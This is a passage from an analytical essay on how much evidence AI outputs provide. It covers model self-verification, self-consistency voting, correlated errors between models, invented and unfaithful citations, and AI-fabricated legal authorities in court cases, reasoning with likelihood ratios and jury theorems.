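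| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |

Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs on which an automatic checker had wavered, so these ratios are probably lower than they would be for ordinary proofs. But some of the rejections were lucky. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, and the figure fell to 55% when it also had to give sound reasons for its verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote undergraduate proofs better than every other model tested except GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, yet its approval was the weakest evidence of a correct proof in the table. A model's skill at solving problems therefore doesn't reliably show how much its approval is worth.

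Leniency also varies with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in an agent's work but was strict about facts and formatting in research reports. GPT-5.4 became more lenient on the research reports. A false acceptance rate measured on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

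The available tests of autumn 2026 models mostly concern proofs by others. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a structured grading procedure for research-level mathematics that cut false acceptances by a factor of up to 2.5 when the model Luna-6 graded written proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that checking olympiad proofs written in ordinary language still relies mainly on experts. Neither paper gives a false acceptance rate for a model judging its own proofs.

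*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that the bias towards a model's own errors grew as models became more capable, so the bias probably carries over from small models to large ones, though its size may differ. Better models are better at spotting errors, but their own errors are also harder to spot. Only a test in which the same model both answers and checks can show which effect is larger.

### Checks that run a program

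In September 2026, Luo, Wei and colleagues ran such a test on ten agents that work on a computer by typing commands (*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*). For each task, they found the first point where an agent had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that moment, and ran the official test. They compared the result with what the agent had concluded from its own checks.

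In one example, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. Before finishing, it tests the script on a typical database address and gets an error that no database called "db:5432" exists, because the script used part of the address as the database's name. The model chose the test, but the error came from the database software, so this kind of self-check brings in some evidence from outside the model.

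The agents checked their work almost every time. They passed 90.3% of their right solutions and nearly 39% of their wrong ones, so a right solution was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Luo and colleagues call a pass weak evidence because only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were right. But that figure is low mainly because few of the first solutions were right, roughly 31% by these rates, so a pass still raised the probability that a solution was right by about 20 percentage points. A reported error was stronger evidence, since 92.7% of the solutions in which an agent reported one were wrong.

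Revision helped these agents far more than it had helped GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They repaired about half of the errors they detected, and the share of tasks they solved rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. But even the most careful of the ten failed to detect more than a quarter of its wrong solutions. An agent that misunderstands a task can write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and its wrong solution will then pass even though the computer runs the test correctly.

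## Does agreement between samples or models count as several witnesses?

Asking a model the same question many times avoids one weakness of self-verification, the model's bias towards its own answers, because no run has access to the others' answers. But nine agreeing runs out of ten shouldn't be counted as nine independent witnesses, because they all come from the same model.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to get better answers. They put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, then sampled many responses and took a vote on only the final answers.

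With 40 runs per question, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Much smaller models gained less.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the method works because different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40% of runs and gives each of twelve different wrong answers on 5%. A single run will probably be wrong, but the most common answer across 51 runs will almost always be right, because each wrong answer appears much less often than the right one.

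Now suppose that the model is still right on 40% of runs, but gives the same wrong answer on the other 60%. A vote of three is wrong if at least two of the runs are wrong, and the chance of that is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

So the vote is wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run. A vote of 51 runs is wrong about 93% of the time. The model is equally accurate in both examples, which differ only in whether its errors are spread across different answers. More samples reveal the model's most common answer, which may or may not be true.

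### Juries, gurus and loaded dice

The classic argument for trusting a majority uses the same arithmetic. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury deciding a yes-or-no question. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than one juror and approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 51 about 93%. These are the figures from the second example with right and wrong swapped. When jurors are right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the verdict less likely to be right.

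*Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why it is hard to satisfy both of Condorcet's conditions, that jurors err independently and that each is right more often than wrong. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they all heard the same evidence. Their errors are closer to independent if we hold the evidence fixed by looking only at trials where it is the same, such as those where a witness lies convincingly. But in those trials each juror is probably wrong more often than right, so the second condition fails.

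Samples from one model show this problem clearly. For a given model and prompt, each run is a separate random draw, so the runs are independent. But the model may be biased towards a wrong answer on that particular question, as a die may be loaded, and more runs only show more clearly which answer it tends to give.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reached a similar conclusion about people. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Goldman showed that the same can be true of followers who sometimes disagree with the guru. If a follower agrees with him 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8, or 1. To add evidence, a second person must be less likely to agree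 when the first is wrong. This can be the case if she saw the event herself, or if she examined the first person's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that opinions can add evidence without being independent, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If people choose their gurus carefully, a sensible person's decision to follow one is some evidence in that guru's favour. But a second sample from the same model doesn't add this kind of evidence, because no such choice was made.

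Two samples from the same model are like two followers of the same guru. The second doesn't follow the first, which it never sees, but both follow whatever preference training gave the model on that question. If the model gives the same answer on every run, right or wrong, the second sample's likelihood ratio for that question is 1, so it adds no evidence. Agreement can still be evidence across many questions if models have stronger preferences for right answers than for wrong ones, and researchers can measure whether they do.

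### How often the favourite answer is right

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest such test, with 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three members of a graduate computing course collected the answers by running each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

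Ding compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation (0 means no relationship) ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. For every model and prompt, it was higher on AIME than on GPQA. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, because wrong answers can be spread across a thousand numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA, although the tests also differ in other ways.

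GPT-4.1 gave the same answer on at least 80% of runs for 77% of the science questions. That answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, while its most common answer was wrong on 52% of the science questions overall, so strong agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right. The table shows how strong this evidence was for several models, using likelihood ratios derived from Ding's published percentages.

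| Model | Most common answer right, all science questions | Right when at least 80% of runs agreed | Likelihood ratio of strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |

The Claude figures are rough because they come from only 48 questions with ten runs each. But in both families, the larger model repeated its answers across runs more often than the mid-sized one without being more accurate, and its agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was correct. A few answer keys may also be wrong, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

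Some of the agreement depended on the options' letters rather than their content. When Ding put the options for 48 questions in three different orders, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for only 35%. Both models chose option D unusually rarely, regardless of its content. Shuffling the options between runs therefore helps prevent agreement on a letter from being mistaken for agreement on an answer.

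Independent draws from a distribution that favors a wrong answer describe wrong majorities well. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, took sets of runs in which the most common answer was wrong. For each set, they used the other sets of runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared agreement in the simulated wrong majorities with agreement in the real ones.

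In Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on science questions and 59% to 78% on AIME. It reproduced essentially all of the agreement in new data that Zhang, Tang and colleagues collected from five open models, using one fixed prompt per test. The shortfall for GPT-4.1 may be because the course members wrote their own prompts, which could have changed the model's preferences from one set of runs to the next. But the two sets of data differ in both models and methods, so the researchers couldn't tell which was responsible. They also don't explain where the preferences come from. Their result does mean that a fixed preference for one wrong answer is usually enough to make fifty runs agree on a falsehood.

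### When a vote makes things worse

If voting amplifies a model's most common answer, it should lower accuracy on every question where that answer is wrong but the model is sometimes right. On a hard test, that could be most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) ran two small open models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

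Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses, though less common. If the right answer comes second with 20% of the runs, a vote can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 percentage points, whereas it can add up to 60 points if the right answer comes first with 40%. Someone who doesn't know whether voting helps or hurts on her question is therefore slightly better off using it, but the vote doesn't make her particular answer safe to rely on.

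A large majority was only a weak sign that the answer was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's runs agreed, the answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. However, Llama scored barely above random guessing on this test, so there was little reason to expect its runs to agree on right answers more than on wrong ones.

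Bahuguna also considered whether, when runs disagree, more weight should go to those in which the model assigned a higher probability to its answer. But when a Qwen run disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically favoured its chosen letter over the next one by at least 780 million to one. On any given question, the model assigned no higher a probability to its answer in right runs than in wrong ones. Bahuguna thinks this is because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability is a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when weighting PaLM's votes by the probability of each whole response gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as counting the votes equally.

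### Changing the question

Newer models make far fewer errors, but many of the errors they still make are just as stable. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They also changed the questions in ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them, reordering the options or adding irrelevant details. For each kind of change, they wrote three variants and scored how well each model's answers agreed.

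Rewording the question is a better test than repeating it, because it can expose errors that depend on the wording. The models were right 91% of the time, and the counts imply that 93% of right answers had a high agreement score, but so did 60% of wrong ones. High agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and raised the probability that an answer was right from 91% to 94%. In 78% of the errors with high agreement, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

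*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had gotten the first wrong as it was if it had gotten the first right. For other models the figure was between 3.0 and 10.7. The paper concludes that false beliefs, not chance, cause the overwhelming majority of errors.

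That conclusion is probably too strong, because difficult questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model guesses on 10 questions out of 100 and gets each wrong 80% of the time, while on the other 90 it errs only 2% of the time. It would then be almost 18 times as likely to err on the second version of a question after an error on the first as after a correct answer, even though it has no false beliefs. To distinguish a false belief from repeated guessing, we have to check whether the wrong answers match, as they did for most of the consistent errors in the finance study.

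### Agreement between different models

When one model's samples share its misconceptions, asking a model from another company helps less than people might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

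Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. In the most striking case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. As far as errors were concerned, a user who consulted both would have had almost exactly one source. The worksheets in *Cooper*, similarly, only looked like a second source.

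Ding found signs of the same thing on a small scale. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed the same 14 of 46 science questions, and on 10 of them they favoured the same wrong option. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but Claude Opus 4.7 shared too few errors with GPT-4.1 to rule out chance. In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items, when independent errors would have produced about 45. Some of that excess must come from questions that are hard for all models.

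Two models may tend to miss the same questions, and they may also tend to give the same wrong answers. Both tendencies reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and they would give the same wrong answer to one or two. An answer they agreed on would be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to miss the same questions, so that both are right on 72 and both wrong on 12, and their wrong answers match on 60% of those 12. They would then agree on 72 right answers and about 7 wrong ones, so an agreed answer would be right about 91% of the time. That is still better than one model's 80%, but about 9% of the agreed answers would be wrong, compared with 2% if the errors were independent.

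Adding more models gives rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He estimated how many independent votes they were worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always err together. With a correlation of 0.39, nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

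The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Still, the panel's majority was right on only 72% of questions overall, so unanimity was fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 4. Kohli's figures may exaggerate the models' errors. He counted an answer as right if it was the most popular among 100 human annotators, and he deliberately included many questions on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared errors could therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

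The pattern is similar in law, where most questions have a more definite answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Kohli's panel also did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible gain on one of three sets of questions. These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because nobody can know which model is best without an answer key. But someone who already has good evidence that one model is better on a subject can easily get less accurate answers by letting weaker models outvote it.

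### What disagreement shows

Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. If a question has only one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, however closely related the runs are. In the finance study, about 40% of wrong answers had a low agreement score, but only about 7% of right ones did. A low score was therefore about five times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, and it lowered confidence in the answer from 91% to 66%. In the example of two models that tend to miss the same questions, each is right only about 38% of the time when they disagree.

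Most of the inconsistent finance answers were right, so disagreement is a better reason to check an answer further than to reject it. It is especially useful for exposing slips, and guesses such as the dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Agreement can also save effort, even where it is weak evidence of truth. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the runs reached a consensus. It needed about 20 runs per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. The rule works because an answer that clearly leads after 20 runs will almost certainly still lead after 50, whether or not it is right.

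The effort saved is useful only if it goes to a more accurate model. Ding also simulated a system that sent science questions to a more expensive model whenever a cheaper one's runs disagreed. At its best, this system got 36% of the questions right, while GPT-4.1 mini alone got 40%. Disagreement correctly identified the harder questions, but the system sent them to GPT-4.1, which was more consistent than mini though no more accurate.

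## Do generated citations bring in an outside source?

A generated citation is model output, even when it points to an outside source. Suppose a chatbot claims that a drug is safe in pregnancy and cites a clinical trial. Another model trained on similar text can share the chatbot's mistake, but the doctors who ran the trial made measurements that no language model influenced. Their errors have different causes from the chatbot's, so the trial would be independent evidence. Until the reader finds the trial, though, she has only a title, some names and perhaps a link, which the model generated in the same way as the claim.

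There are four things to test about a generated citation:

1. **Existence:** is there such a source?
2. **Content:** does the source contain what the model attributes to it?
3. **Support:** if so, is that a good reason to believe the claim?
4. **Reliance:** did the answer come from the source, or did the model answer first and attach a source afterwards?

A cited source can contain a claim without supporting it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, includes an example. In 2025 a BBC journalist asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, and it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a real BBC article from 2006, which can't show what is happening now, even if it was accurate at the time.

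A reference's likely flaws depend largely on where the model got it. A model without a search tool has to recall references from training. It can usually reproduce the title of a famous paper, but for an obscure subject it may combine plausible authors, title words and a journal into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist. Even if the paper is real, the model can't consult it, so it also describes the contents from memory.

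In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection or the web, adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt, and has the model mark which passage supports each sentence of its answer. Because the passages exist before the model writes the answer, the cited sources are usually real. These citations fail mostly on content, support and reliance.

### References that don't exist

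In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for lists of 10 to 30 papers in each of 40 fields of computer science. A program searched bibliographic databases and the web for each title and rejected those with no close match. It rejected 50.3% of about 332,000 references. The rejection rate was 14% for DeepSeek's model, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers checked 400 rejections by hand and agreed with 392 of them.

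References dated 2000 failed 28% of the time and those dated 2025 failed 99%, probably because the models had seen few papers from 2025 in training. These rates may not apply to ordinary use, where people want a source for a particular claim. When Xu and colleagues repeated a request, real references came back more consistently than invented ones. Asking again can therefore help here, because an invented title is usually more like a guess than a stable false belief.

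When Xu and colleagues asked models whether references were real, the models did worse than chance on average. Each model was given 50 real and 50 faulty references from published papers, with web search switched on. On average, the models accepted 31% of the real references and 55% of the faulty ones. A "valid" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.57, making it slight evidence that the reference was faulty. Results this far below chance suggest that something about the sample misled the models. For example, some of the faulty entries were real papers with the wrong title, and a model could easily recognise the paper and miss the mistake. Baidu's ERNIE was a partial exception, accepting only six references, all of them real.

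Asking a model for sources can itself lead it to invent them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten commercial models and found that none of the models offered references unless the prompt asked for them. Someone who doubts a claim and asks a model without a search tool for its source may get an invented reference she would not otherwise have seen.

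Systems that search before answering can do much better, although turning on search made no consistent difference in the tests by Xu and colleagues. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep research agents, which search and read sources before compiling a report. The task was to find up to 20 pre-2005 papers with measurements of how a heart protein binds calcium. Over five runs each, five of the agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no references. But even the best agent missed about half the papers on an expert list, and 37% of the real papers the agents cited were closed or paywalled, so many readers couldn't have opened them.

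*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses these systems cite are invented. It also notes that studies of whether sources support claims often assume that the links work. If 10% of the links are invented and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all the citations support their claims.

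### Invented references in print

Authors and reviewers remove some invented references before publication, but many get through. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some references fail to match for other reasons, such as formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the excess over the failure rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social science preprints. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

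In 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review.

The true scale is uncertain. The PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% implies roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. An audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found an invented reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The estimates probably differ partly because the *Lancet* audit identified particular invented references, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from a trend. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. Both audits show a steep rise in invented references.

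Hand-checked counts from AI conferences fall between the two. Xu and colleagues found invalid references, including some with badly wrong titles, in 1.61% of the 2025 papers at eight AI and security conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that a detection company scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

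In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of those who reviewed papers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

### Real sources with the wrong contents

Searching for a source's title can show whether it exists, but checking its content requires reading it. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 broadcasters checked the sourcing of 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers were to 30 news questions, asked in 14 languages in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, meaning that the cited page didn't support the claim, that there was no source, or that the answer made wrong or uncheckable statements about where its information came from. The rate was 72% for Gemini and between 15%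 and 24% for the others.

The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged it to attribute claims to that material that weren't there. The raters also worked for the broadcasters and may have been stricter than other readers.

Quotation marks did not reliably mean that someone had said the words. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in those quotes. A BBC article on a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors quoted a union leader saying her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity cited the article but changed her words to "drastic pay reductions". The same answer contained two other quotations that the journalists couldn't find anywhere.

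Newer systems still have this problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the strongest models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the citations were factually accurate. An earlier benchmark gave higher accuracy figures, from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search, but it used different questions and scoring, so the difference doesn't show that systems have become worse. Within the newer test, the gap between relevance and accuracy means that a reader who only checks that a page is on the right subject will miss many of the errors.

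Medical answers have similar problems. The SourceCheckup study compared statements in chatbots' medical answers with the sources they cited. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved those sources. The article adds that a source can also be inadequate for the reader's purpose, for example because it is out of date or studied a different population. A trial in healthy men may support a general statement about a drug's safety without showing whether the drug is safe for a pregnant woman.

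### Courts after Mata

Courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-invented material since *Mata*, according to a database described in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases. In one recent case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that the newspaper understood the precedent came from an AI answer during an internet search. So even a reference that turns up in a web search may not come from a document the search found.

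These totals include only errors that somebody caught. An opponent can expose an invented case by failing to find it, but has to read a real one to discover that a brief misdescribes it. Misdescriptions of real cases are therefore probably more common than the totals suggest.

A Delaware dispute over legal fees shows how inaccurate descriptions of legal authorities can survive a correction. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's account in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and that nobody had properly verified the citations. His corrected version only removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law and left the inaccurate descriptions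 in place. When the defendants objected, he insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

One of them was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. Will read the case and found no such principle in it. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, so the brief had cited a real case that didn't support its claim. With the quotation marks removed, the brief no longer claimed to give the court's exact words, but it still claimed that the court had held something like this.

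In July Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She later made him pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm, according to Brinsa in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. Because the tool was a version of Perplexity, which searches for sources, its citations were more likely to be real than those Schwartz got from ChatGPT in 2023, and any errors in them were harder to catch.

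The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) had seen the same problem the year before. A motion quoted *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* as holding that a party can't decide on its own to stop exchanging evidence. *Deutsch* is a real case, but it concerned a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge couldn't find the quotation in any case from any court.

A model given the right document may still describe it inaccurately. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 because his brief in a murder appeal contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. He told the court that he had given ChatGPT a transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Comparing the summary with the real transcript, which he had, would have exposed the invented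 witnesses.

### Confirming the easy details

The Delaware lawyer's reply that his authorities were real resembles an argument the US Supreme Court rejected in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told Miami police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young Black men there, one in a plaid shirt. They had no other reason to suspect him, but they searched him and found a gun. The state argued that the tip was reliable because the officers had confirmed the place and the description.

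The justices unanimously held the search unlawful. An accurate description helps the police find the person the caller means, but it doesn't show that the caller knows anything about a hidden gun. Anybody who walked past the bus stop could have described the shirt. The officers would have seen the shirt whether or not the accusation was true, so it had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of the gun. Finding the gun couldn't justify the search, because its legality depended on what the officers had reason to believe beforehand.

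A model can easily learn titles, authors and dates from reference lists without learning what a paper found. Confirming that *Perconti* exists identifies the decision the brief means, but gives almost no evidence about whether the decision contains the principle. The check has some value, because a model that has learned the title may also have learned some of the contents, but given the measured gap between working links and accurate citations, we should rely on it very little.

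Some details are harder than others to get right by guessing. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police that a woman would leave a certain apartment at a certain time and drive a brown station wagon to a named motel, carrying cocaine. The police watched her make most of the trip before they stopped her. The Supreme Court called the case a close one but allowed the stop, because a passer-by could not have predicted her movements. Similarly, if a model gives a page number and an exact sentence, and the reader finds that sentence on that page, she has confirmed something the model was unlikely to guess. She still has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim, just as a caller could know the woman's travel plans without knowing what was in her bag.

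### Did the answer come from the source?

A citation can be accurate even if the model didn't use the cited source to produce its answer. Suppose a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes the answer, and then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to make it.

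Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to cite sources. After the model answered a question from five retrieved passages, they copied a few words of the answer into a passage it had not cited for those words, then asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

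Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, though the article was still available. On three question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved this way, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did about the same or slightly worse.

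The comparison showed that part of the original method was misleading. When a passage was already cited for another sentence, the model still cited it somewhere in the answer 79% to 90% of the time after the planting. These high rates don't show that the planting caused the citations, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited, so the rate without planting was 100%. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported may have the same flaw.

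The corrected figures show that the model sometimes chooses a citation by matching words, but even they don't directly measure reliance. The model may still have learned the answer from the article on Heath Ledger and then attached the wrong marker.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct method. They took a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact instead of the altered one, its answer must have come from memory. This happened for 1.2% of claims with the smallest of five Qwen models and 13.3% with the largest, which had about 15 billion parameters. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 15.7%.

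The four largest of the six models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as they did for their other answers. The researchers had removed the original date from every passage, so each of these citations pointed to a passage that contradicted the answer.

The rates depend on how the researchers changed the dates. One model gave the date it remembered instead of the one in the passage 4.6% of the time when the date was moved by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when it was moved by more than a century. A reader might also ignore a source that put a modern event in the wrong century. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model reported both the passage's date and the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed to be wrong, which is better than choosing either date.

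Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard program for judging whether a passage supports a claim, and it did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory. The program was bad at noticing a wrong date. In this experiment the cited passages disagreed with the answers from memory, and for one model the researchers examined closely, a simple search for the date would have caught all 35 of those answers and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages. The researchers instead explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That explanation does apply to ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so a support check can't show which of them produced the answer.

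Whether the model relied on a cited source stops mattering once the reader opens it and finds that it supports the claim. The source is then evidence regardless of how the model found it, as the factors of 391 were. If she doesn't open it, the citation is only the model's claim to have based its answer on a source, which is no better supported than "upon double-checking" was in *Mata*.

Opening the cited source may not be enough, because a system that answers from memory and then searches for agreement may cite the one page that agrees and leave out the rest. Suppose that 80% of relevant pages state a true claim and 10% repeat a false one. Support from a page picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8. But a system that looks through 20 pages and cites any that agrees will find support for nearly every true claim and, if the pages err independently, for 88% of false ones.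 The ratio falls to about 1.1. The reader can't tell the two cases apart from the cited page, because she doesn't see the other 19. A new search without the model's answer in the query would give her a fairer sample.

### Circular reporting

Even if a reader has opened several sources, they may all rely on a single one. In circular reporting, reports seem to confirm one another but all trace back to the same origin. The shop's letter in *Cooper* was a small example, because it repeated a date that Cooper himself had supplied.

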